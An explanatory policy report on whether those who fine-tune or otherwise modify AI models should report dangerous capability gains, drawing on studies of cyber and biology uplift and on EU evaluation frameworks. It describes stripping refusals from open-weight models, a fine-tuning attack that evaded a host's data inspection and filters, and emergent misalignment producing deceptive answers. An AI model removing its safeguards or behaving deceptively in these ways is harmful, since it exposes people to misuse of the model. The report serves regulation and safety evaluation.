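# Notification duties when a modified AI model gains dangerous capability

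## Modified models and who could owe notice to whom

A notification duty obliges someone who learns of a danger to tell someone else who can act on it. The idea has come up in AI policy for modified models. Most organisations that build products on a large AI model take one that another company trained and change it to suit their own work. Sometimes the changed model does harmful things that the original could not do or would refuse to do. A notification duty would require whoever changed the model (the modifier) to report this to whoever trained it (the original developer) or to a regulator. A duty can also require the original developer to warn modifiers about risks it already knows of.

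Legislators have so far focused mostly on original developers, who tend to have the money and staff for safety work. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) see a gap in this approach, because a modifier can undo the precautions that the law demands of the original developer. They recommend that governments publish voluntary guidance for original developers and modifiers, and require original developers to plan for modification. They would impose binding duties on modifiers only where the other measures leave the risk too high.

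### From the original developer to the user

Several parties help build and distribute a large model. Cloud companies and chip makers supply the computing power for training, data firms supply the material, and the original developer trains the model. A hub or a host then makes it available. Hubs, such as Hugging Face, are websites where people publish and download models. Hosts, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, let customers use models on the cloud company's own machines. Modifiers adapt the model and pass the result on to users, sometimes through an app store. One company may fill several of these roles. Williams and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which trains models and also runs a store for customised versions of them. Modifiers range from individuals and university groups to multinationals, and some are malicious.

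How much the original developer can see depends on how the modifier gets access to the model. With a hosted model, the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. A modifier sends in training examples and gets access to a fine-tuned version, meaning one trained further on a comparatively small set of data. The host can inspect the examples, test the result and cut the customer off. These checks can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used the interface open to customers to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. The researchers got past both the inspection of their training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

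Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run copies on machines with no connection to the original developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists private hosting among the benefits, since no data goes back to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and AISI describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

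The original developer of an open-weight model has little evidence of who has modified it. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026. The download page that carries Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), shows 410,074 downloads in a month and lists three fine-tuned versions. The download count doesn't show how many people have the model, and the list includes only versions that somebody chose to publish there. A version fine-tuned on a private server would not appear. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a blog post by an Italian IT firm, the licence lets anyone fine-tune the model and distribute the result. It adds one condition to a standard permissive licence: a company that sells access to the model, and whose group has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months, must first pass a security review by Z.ai. Everyone else may modify the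 model without telling Z.ai.

A hypothetical start-up with a dozen employees wants to sell a service that checks customers' code for security flaws. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on rented servers with examples of known flaws and their repairs. The new version is better at spotting flaws. But when an engineer asks it to show that one of the flaws is real, it writes a working exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in. It then does the same for the next two flaws. The start-up now also has an attack tool, which is much better than anyone there expected.

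### Ways of changing a model

In fine-tuning, the start-up's method, a modifier can train the model on example answers or on people's ratings of its answers, or can train only a small set of added parameters. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models into one, usually with no further training. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of the first. Adding tools lets a model use something outside itself, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that breaks a task into steps and passes results between steps or between copies of the model.

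Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank changes to a model from light to heavy. The lightest include a customer writing prompts carefully, adjusting a setting such as the randomness of the answers, or having the model consult the customer's own documents. Fine-tuning ranks well above these, and distillation ranks highest.

A duty written for fine-tuning fits the other methods badly. A merged model can have two or more original developers, and the modifier may not know which parent model contributed the dangerous capability. Scaffolding doesn't change the parameters, so a rule that depends on further training would not cover it. With distillation, the original developer may never have consented to the use of its model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2,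 the predecessor of GLM-5.3, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. But a company that had illegally distilled a model would be unlikely to notify the original developer about the result.

### New ability and lost refusals

Removing a model's safeguards gives users access to capabilities the model already had. Williams and colleagues describe a model trained to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. A modifier might train away the refusal, exposing whatever information on the subject the model already contained. Open weights make this easy. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust these are. A modifier can also weaken safeguards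 unintentionally. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data had this effect.

A capability gain means that the modified model can do a task the original could not do even when someone pushed it to its best. GLM-5.3 comes close to a documented case. Z.ai made it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, by further training alone, and it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for real flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew beyond what the company was aiming for. This case is much like the start-up's, except that Z.ai was modifying its own model and so had no other developer to notify.

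The method notes in the *GLM-5.3* card describe how Z.ai ran the new model on the exploitation tests, but not how the old one was run. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the most out of a model. Elicitation seems unlikely to explain a doubling, but the strict definition of a capability gain requires someone to check.

A notice that a modified model has gained capability is more useful to the original developer than a notice that its safeguards have been removed. The developer can find out what its model does without refusals by testing a version that has none, so from a report of safeguard removal it mainly learns that somebody has done what it should have expected. A capability gain may be new information. Some models' safeguards are also weak to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the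 spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result agrees with AISI's experience with other recent open-weight models, whose safeguards hardly hindered testers.

A modifier may add a capability and weaken refusals at the same time. The start-up's fine-tuning could have taught the model to write exploits, made it less likely to refuse to write them, or both. To find out, the start-up would have to remove the refusals from a copy of the original model and test whether that copy can write exploits for the same flaws.

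### Four possible notices

A notice can travel along four paths. For each, the table shows what the notice might contain in the start-up's case and how the recipient could use it.

| Notice | Content in the start-up's case | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier to original developer (an upward report) | Fine-tuning your model on this kind of data produced a version that writes working exploits | Repeat the experiment, warn other modifiers, change the next release; with a hosted model, also restrict access |
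| Modifier to regulator | The same facts, and who can use the new version | Ask for tests or safeguards, compare reports about different developers' models, alert the people who defend the software at risk |
| Original developer to modifiers (a downward warning) | Training this model to find flaws also makes it better at exploiting them | Test for exploit-writing before selling anything, leave out the riskiest data, limit who gets access |
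| Original developer to regulator | Somebody's version of our model has a dangerous ability | Investigate a modifier over whom the developer has no hold |

Williams and colleagues' options include some version of all four. Modifiers would report incidents to the original developer, the authorities or both. Original developers would tell modifiers when a change seems to have raised the risk, and those that monitor their customers' fine-tuning would report forbidden changes to the regulator.

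How much a recipient can do depends again on whether the model is hosted. The original developer of a hosted model could suspend the fine-tuned version the same day it read the start-up's report. The developer of a downloaded model cannot disable or change the start-up's copy or anyone else's. It can improve its next release and try to warn other modifiers, though it does not know most of them. A regulator with jurisdiction and legal powers over the start-up could do more about the start-up's copy.

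### Registering, reporting a capability, reporting an incident

Discussions of reporting often run together three duties that fall due at different times.

An authority learns from registration that a model, or a plan to modify one, exists. In one example from Williams and colleagues, a modifier must register if it plans to modify any model above a set level of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The start-up would file its entry before the fine-tuning began, so the entry would contain nothing about exploits. The entry would be the same if the project had produced nothing.

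A capability report describes what a modified model can now do, before anyone is harmed. The start-up would make its report in the week the engineer saw the exploits work. Z.ai voluntarily did something similar in August 2026. It published the exploitation scores when it announced GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks for safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners had access during the delay, in controlled environments.

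Under an incident-reporting duty, the start-up would have to report an event after it happens, for example when a customer, or a thief who has copied the model, uses it to break into a hospital's network. Such a report involves less guesswork because something has happened, but it comes too late to protect the hospital. It can also be hard to connect the event with the modification. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models surprisingly scarce in early 2025. They suspected that this was partly because a causal link is difficult to prove, and they noted that journalists focus on the misuse and seldom on whether someone had altered the underlying model. Their worked example of a reporting duty for modifiers is an incident report, so even if a legislature adopted it word for word, the start-up would not have to disclose its exploit-writing model until somebody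 misused it.

### What each side knows

The start-up knows which training examples it chose and how long the fine-tuning ran, while the original developer knows what went into the base model's training, which dangerous abilities its testers looked for, and how close the model came to having them. Hacker and Holweg treat a modified model's output as the joint work of both parties and divide the testing accordingly. The original developer tests the base model under general conditions, and the modifier tests the adapted model in its intended setting. They add that if someone keeps a copy of the base model, it can be given the same harmful request to see whether the fault existed before the modification.

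The start-up has such a copy because it downloaded one. Williams and colleagues think that a modifier who holds the weights may be better equipped to find the risks of a change than one who fine-tunes through a hosted interface. Open weights therefore let the modifier examine the model as closely as its skill and budget allow, though the original developer sees almost nothing.

Yet both parties could do their share of the testing properly and still miss the danger. The original developer ran its tests before the start-up's version existed, and it cannot anticipate every change someone might make. The start-up measures how many flaws its tool finds in customers' code, because that is the service it sells. Neither has a reason to test whether this version writes exploits.

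It would help if the start-up and the original developer pooled what they know, but Z.ai's experience suggests that this may not be enough. Z.ai made both the original model and the change to it, so it already had all the information that the other two companies would have to combine. The model's cyber skill still grew faster than Z.ai expected, and the company needed exploitation tests to find out by how much. The start-up has run no such tests and knows about the exploits because an engineer happened to ask for one. If the engineer had asked for something else, a duty to report known capability gains would not have led to a report.

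## How much modification can raise dangerous capability

A duty to report capability gains is of little use if modifiers rarely produce such gains. There is good evidence that a modifier can greatly improve a model at a narrow task for little money. The evidence on dangerous tasks is more mixed. In 2025 OpenAI used a large budget to fine-tune one of its own models for hacking and barely improved it. In 2026 an independent team of seven made substantial gains with three models that another company had trained.

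### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, because ten extra points in maths may be a bigger or smaller advance than ten extra points in general knowledge. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such improvements into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the modification. A gain of 5 means that the modification helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

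Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a fairly small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. They estimate that GPT-3's training took 20 times as much compute, so the fine-tuning improved results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used in the model's original training.

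Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some techniques needed no training but made the model much more expensive to run.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training compute) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
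| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths texts | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in maths | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Scaffolding that lets copies of a model share out a task | Over 10 in coding | None | About 80 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues worked only from scores in other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are mostly narrow, so a model with a gain of 20 in maths may be no better at anything else. None of the tests in the table measured a dangerous ability. Original developers now use many of these techniques before they release a model, which leaves less for a modifier to add.

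A later estimate concerns reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain at roughly 10, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. About half of the gain in one family of models came from longer thinking during use. The original developers did this training, so the figure shows how much further training can achieve, but not what a typical modifier would.

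### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the trainer rewards good results.

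Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its general abilities stayed intact.

For biology, they trained the model to answer questions with the help of a web browser. The training material came from public and internal collections and included laboratory procedures with errors they had inserted for the model to find. They gave the model four tests of their own and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests, with three open-weight models from Chinese companies and, on some tests, with human experts.

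On OpenAI's four tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though its lead was often small or within the margin of error. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though its training targeted that skill.

The largest jump was on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats. The original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browser access and the removal of refusals, so a large part of this jump came from removing safeguards.

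For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept back the professional-level challenges for testing. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. On five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints.

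The methods that had helped in biology did little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

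They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them by luck. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system. But anyone who has a copy of the target's code can try in private, as the start-up could with its customers' code.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and found that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

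Part of this argument rests on a comparison with models already available. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably understated how dangerous those models could become and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. They also point out that judging each release by what it adds has a weakness, because a series of small steps could still reach a dangerous level.

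METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds for "High", so outsiders cannot tell how far below them the model fell. METR also noted that the test would not cover a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the weights for others to build on. OpenAI's worst case was therefore a malicious actor with a limited budget. A legitimate company with more resources might go further by accident, and a notification duty could reveal its results.

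### Larger gains in hacking

Other teams have improved models' hacking ability far more than OpenAI did. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker had eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and no outside help. Within those limits, they raised an AI agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

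The closest parallel to the start-up is a seven-person independent team. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models on about 164,000 worked examples, most of them security tasks. The models' success rates rose by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag challenges. One of the models scored 63.24% on CyberGym and ranked tenth on the public leaderboard on September 1, 2026.

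The amount of training data may explain much of the difference from OpenAI's result. Wallace and colleagues list their small training set as a limitation, and it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Li and colleagues had far more examples and started from models about a year newer, which may have been less prone to the general failures that limited gpt-oss. For both reasons, OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning added little to hacking ability is a poor guide to what a modifier could do with a model released in 2026.

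Some of the team's improvement may not count as a capability gain. One part of their method was meant to recover abilities that earlier processing had weakened but not removed, and a skilled tester might have brought out some of those abilities without any new training. The published scores compare the new models with the starting models, but a strict test would compare them with the best results a skilled tester could get from the starting models.

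Li and colleagues set out to build models with strong cyber skills, whereas the start-up wanted only to improve flaw-finding. The best evidence for unintended gains is still Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3, whose skill at exploiting flaws grew more than the company intended. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence from chemistry. It found that open-weight models closed about 40% of the gap to a frontier model on chemical-weapons tasks after fine-tuning on harmless material. These models had already lost their refusals, so removing refusals can't explain the improvement. The researchers were looking for this effect, but a company with an innocent purpose could produce it unintentionally.

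Small models can also outperform larger ones at a narrow task. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) describes a game in which a model must defend a computer network. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters scored about 217, where lower is better. The best commercial model without fine-tuning scored 511, which was worse than the 480 from spreading the defences evenly. The commercial models were from their makers' cheaper ranges, so the comparison did not include frontier models. Still, the result suggests that a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do after specialised training.

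### Restoring knowledge left out of training

An original developer can remove hazardous material from a model's training data to try to keep the model from learning it. If a modifier then trains the model on that material, the model gains a capability in the strict sense, because the original had never learned the material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protection lasts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and used automatic filters to remove biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models had much less knowledge of these topics but were just as good at other things. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood this more than ten times as long as safeguards added after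 training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant scientific abstract in the question. A modifier who adds a search tool could therefore restore some of the missing ability without changing the model's parameters.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing this filter in ten thousand steps would cost less than $100 in computing, provided the attacker had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model. Several of them work at AISI.

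Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences and can help predict what a mutation will do. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. The models trained without viral proteins did worse on tasks involving viruses and about as well on the rest. The gap on viral tasks grew with model size. Moving from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about mutations in viruses, but the models trained without viral proteins got only 36% of the improvement that the others did, compared with 99% for mutations in other proteins.

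Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and took less than 0.5% as much data as the original training, in line with the low costs that Davidson and colleagues had found. Recovery cost more for larger models, so filtering might protect a very large model better. The tests measured how well a model handles viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to translate such scores into a risk of harm.

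The same pattern may hold for genome models. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on such viruses improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the missing ability fine-tuning restored.

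Filtering training data may also reduce a model's capability less than a developer hopes. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology texts in gpt-oss's training data, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were about what they would have expected without the cut. They took this as a hint that an attacker would gain little by restoring the texts. A developer with a stricter filter has more to lose from such an attack. It knows what it removed and should expect someone to restore it, but it could still learn from a report how cheaply that can be done and how well the restored model works.

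### Stronger models to start from

The more capable a model already is, the less modification it needs to become dangerous. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it also completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable network in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it a way in.

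Lawfare reported that month that AISI had estimated that the spring's leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, and judged Kimi K3 a significant advance on them. Someone with modest skills who modifies an open-weight model can therefore start with capabilities that were at the frontier less than a year earlier.

These results are for Kimi K3 as Moonshot made it, so they give a lower bound on what a modified version could do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats tests on deliberately fine-tuned versions, like OpenAI's, as necessary before anyone releases open weights.

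### Changes in willingness and conduct

Many modifications make a model more dangerous without teaching it anything. Open-weight models already modified not to refuse requests are easy to find, and a pilot test that the Combating Terrorism Center described in July 2026 found almost no guardrails on them. Modification can also remove safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, it quickly lost a safeguard that its makers had added after the main training.

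Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described how models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This is mildly reassuring for the start-up, whose training examples present flaws openly and show how to repair them.

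A model does not gain capability just by losing its refusals or becoming misaligned. A model that has lost its refusals will do things it could already do, and a misaligned model has different tendencies but not necessarily new skills. The distinction can be hard to see from outside, since in each case a user gets harmful output that the original model would not have given. It matters for a notification duty because safeguard removal is so common. If everyone whose modified model refused less had to report it, the few reports of new abilities could be hard to find.

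### The record of real harm

Most of this evidence comes from tests. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models in early 2025, and later evidence does not clearly overturn that finding. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as something yet to happen. Such attacks are only the most extreme cases, and their absence does not show how often criminals use modified models for ordinary hacking or fraud.

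A 2026 incident shows how hard such cases are to classify. Lawfare describes hacking that involved Hugging Face and several OpenAI models, including one not yet released. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. But OpenAI was testing its own models, so there was no outside modifier who could have sent it a report.

Image models are probably the clearest exception to the scarcity. Williams and colleagues mention a UK bill with a new offence aimed at AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The harm there comes from a deliberate change, and the person who makes it is very unlikely to report it.

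The scarcity of recorded harm is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because such harm is hard to trace. It also makes the benefit of a notification duty hard to estimate, so a legislature would have to justify the duty mainly by what modified models can do in tests. The start-up would have to recognise that its own model was dangerous before anyone had been harmed.

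## How a capability gain would be detected

The start-up discovered its model's new skill because an engineer happened to ask for an exploit. To find such gains reliably, someone has to give the original and modified models the same dangerous tasks and compare the results. A mistake at any step can hide a real gain or produce a false one.

### Testing the model before and after

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to test whether a model could help with hacking or with biological, chemical and similar weapons. An automated test gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers by computer. It is easy to repeat, but it captures little of the trial and error of real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to draw dangerous abilities out of the model. A human uplift trial measures how well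 people perform with the model's help.

An automated test suits the start-up, because an exploit either works or doesn't. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) compares several hacking tests by what they can show and how much work they take. In HonestCyberEval, the tester gives the model the piece of code that contains a planted flaw. Real attackers get no such hint, so success proves little, but a model that fails even with the hint is unlikely to find and exploit a flaw alone. The test also costs little to run. BountyBench is closer to what security experts do and covers a wider range of tasks, but the tester has to set up several systems and pay for more computing. The start-up could run HonestCyberEval first, then BountyBench only if its model succeeds.

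The tasks also have to be hard enough, because an improvement won't show if the original model already solves nearly all of them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative and that models' recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones. The start-up must also leave out flaws that were in its fine-tuning data, or it will be testing the model's memory.

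Next, the tester gets the best possible performance out of the original model by using a copy that doesn't refuse requests, giving it suitable tools and instructions, and letting it work for long enough. In hacking tests, UK AISI found that models could complete longer tasks when testers let them generate more text, so a test with a low limit on text underestimates them. If the start-up spent three months refining the instructions for its own version but only an afternoon on the original's, much of the measured gain could come from the better instructions.

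The modified model then gets the same tools, time and number of attempts. Spending limits need particular care. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measures the cost of AI agents that attack and defend computer systems. Its testers stop any run that goes over budget and count it as a failure. Under such a rule, a modified model that merely works faster would seem to have learned new tasks. The tester can check for this by giving the original model a larger budget on the tasks it failed.

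Cost also matters when the tester compares the results. The security firm Irregular argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* that a task is practically solved even if a model succeeds only 1.7% of the time, as long as the attempts are affordable. If each attempt cost $10, for example, one success would cost about $590 on average. An original model with that success rate can already do the task, so a duty to report only strictly new abilities would not cover a modified version that succeeds every time, even though each success would be about 60 times cheaper. Irregular counts a fall in the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000 as a real change in danger, and this seems right, since many more people can afford the lower price.

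Finally, the tester has to allow for chance. Suppose the original model solves 20 of 100 tasks and the modified model solves 30. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the modified model may be no better. With the same success rates on 400 tasks, the interval would run from about 4 to 16 points, which is good evidence of a gain. This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the models task by task usually gives a narrower interval. Some of Wallace and colleagues' intervals for gpt-oss were several points wide, especially in the hacking tests.

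### When a lost refusal looks like a new ability

A tester who leaves the original's refusals in place will measure the wrong thing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, separate what a model can do from what it is willing to do:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Suppose a model's score is its accuracy, the share of technical questions it gets right, multiplied by its compliance rate, the share of dangerous requests it answers. An original model with 60% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 3%. After fine-tuning, it has 70% accuracy and 95% compliance, so it scores 66.5%. The original would have scored 57% at the same compliance rate. Lost refusals therefore account for 54 points of the 63.5-point rise and better knowledge for only 9.5, although the whole rise could be mistaken for new capability.

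To measure accuracy, Dombrowski and colleagues use almost 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. The software also records whichever answer letter the model rates most probable, even where the model would have refused to answer. This gives a fair baseline without changing the model. This method doesn't help with exploits, which have no answer letters, so the start-up still needs a refusal-free copy of the original model.

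In the two model families that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, the gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size. So the larger the original model, the more a careless evaluator could mistake lost refusals for new ability.

### The Joint Research Centre's measures of change

The most developed official work on comparing a model with its modified version comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In October 2025 it published six studies by outside experts to inform the application of the EU AI Act. One of them, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), examines when a modified model has changed enough that it should count as a new one. The question matters because the Act places duties on the provider of each general-purpose model. The study proposes two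 ways to measure the change directly.

The first uses a capability profile, a list of four numbers that describe how well a model copes with four kinds of mental work:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a mass of information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

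The companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), explains how to measure a model's level in each domain. Another AI model rates how much each of more than 16,000 test questions demands in each domain. To score a model on reasoning at level 3, the tester takes the questions with a reasoning demand of 3 and leaves out any that demand more than 3 in another domain. The model's level in a domain is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale on people, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 3.

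Once each model has a profile, the tester can calculate the distance between the profiles. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes in all four domains, whether they are rises or falls. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it takes every domain into account and successive changes add up. If one modification raises comprehension by 0.3 and a later one raises reasoning by 0.3, the L1 distance from the original is 0.6. The L-infinity distance is still 0.3, so a modifier could improve one domain after another by 0.3 without increasing it. L1 isn't additive if a later change reverses an earlier one.

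The second approach compares the models' answers question by question. It uses a score called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which other researchers had developed to compare pairs of models on multiple-choice tests:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The tester computes observed agreement by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give each answer option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models as accurate as these would reach by chance. It equals ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1), where a and b are the average probabilities the two models give the correct option, and n is the number of options in every question.

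A CAPA score of 1 means the models always choose the same answer with complete certainty. A score of 0 means they agree as often as two independent models would, and −1 means they disagree completely. Suppose two models answer four-option questions with full confidence. One is right 60% of the time, the other 70%, and they choose the same option on 80% of questions. Independent models with these accuracies would be expected to agree at a rate of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3/3 = 0.46, so CAPA is (0.80 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or about 0.63.

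The two approaches can give different results. A modified model might answer the same number of questions correctly at each level of difficulty as the original, but not the same questions. This would lower CAPA and leave the profile unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of abilities, and a profile captures broad change.

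Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They consider that a legal and policy choice, and the people who make it may need to know how many modified models each possible threshold would cover, which is data the researchers did not have.

### Why a narrow attack tool would slip through

A regulator might use the same profiles to decide which modifiers must report a dangerous gain. The invented figures below show what could happen if it did. The last column gives the result of a separate hacking test on 100 flaws.

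| Model | Capability profile | L1 distance from original | L-infinity distance | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless general upgrade | (3.3, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Narrow attack tool | (3, 3, 3.1, 3.3) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40 |

The harmless upgrade's L1 distance is three times the attack tool's. With a threshold of 1, the regulator would hear about the upgrade but not the attack tool. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch both, along with many other harmless models. No L1 threshold catches the attack tool alone. L-infinity can't separate the two models because it gives them the same score. Both distances also ignore direction, so a model that got worse by 0.3 in every domain would also score 1.2 on L1.

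Pacchiardi and colleagues write that profiles suit a regulator who wants to count a model as new when its behaviour changes broadly, and not when it only gets better at a few specific tasks. They also mention that fine-tuning could make a model highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters, but leave that problem outside their study. Leaving it out is reasonable for their own question, since a model that has learned to write exploits may still be the same model for most purposes.

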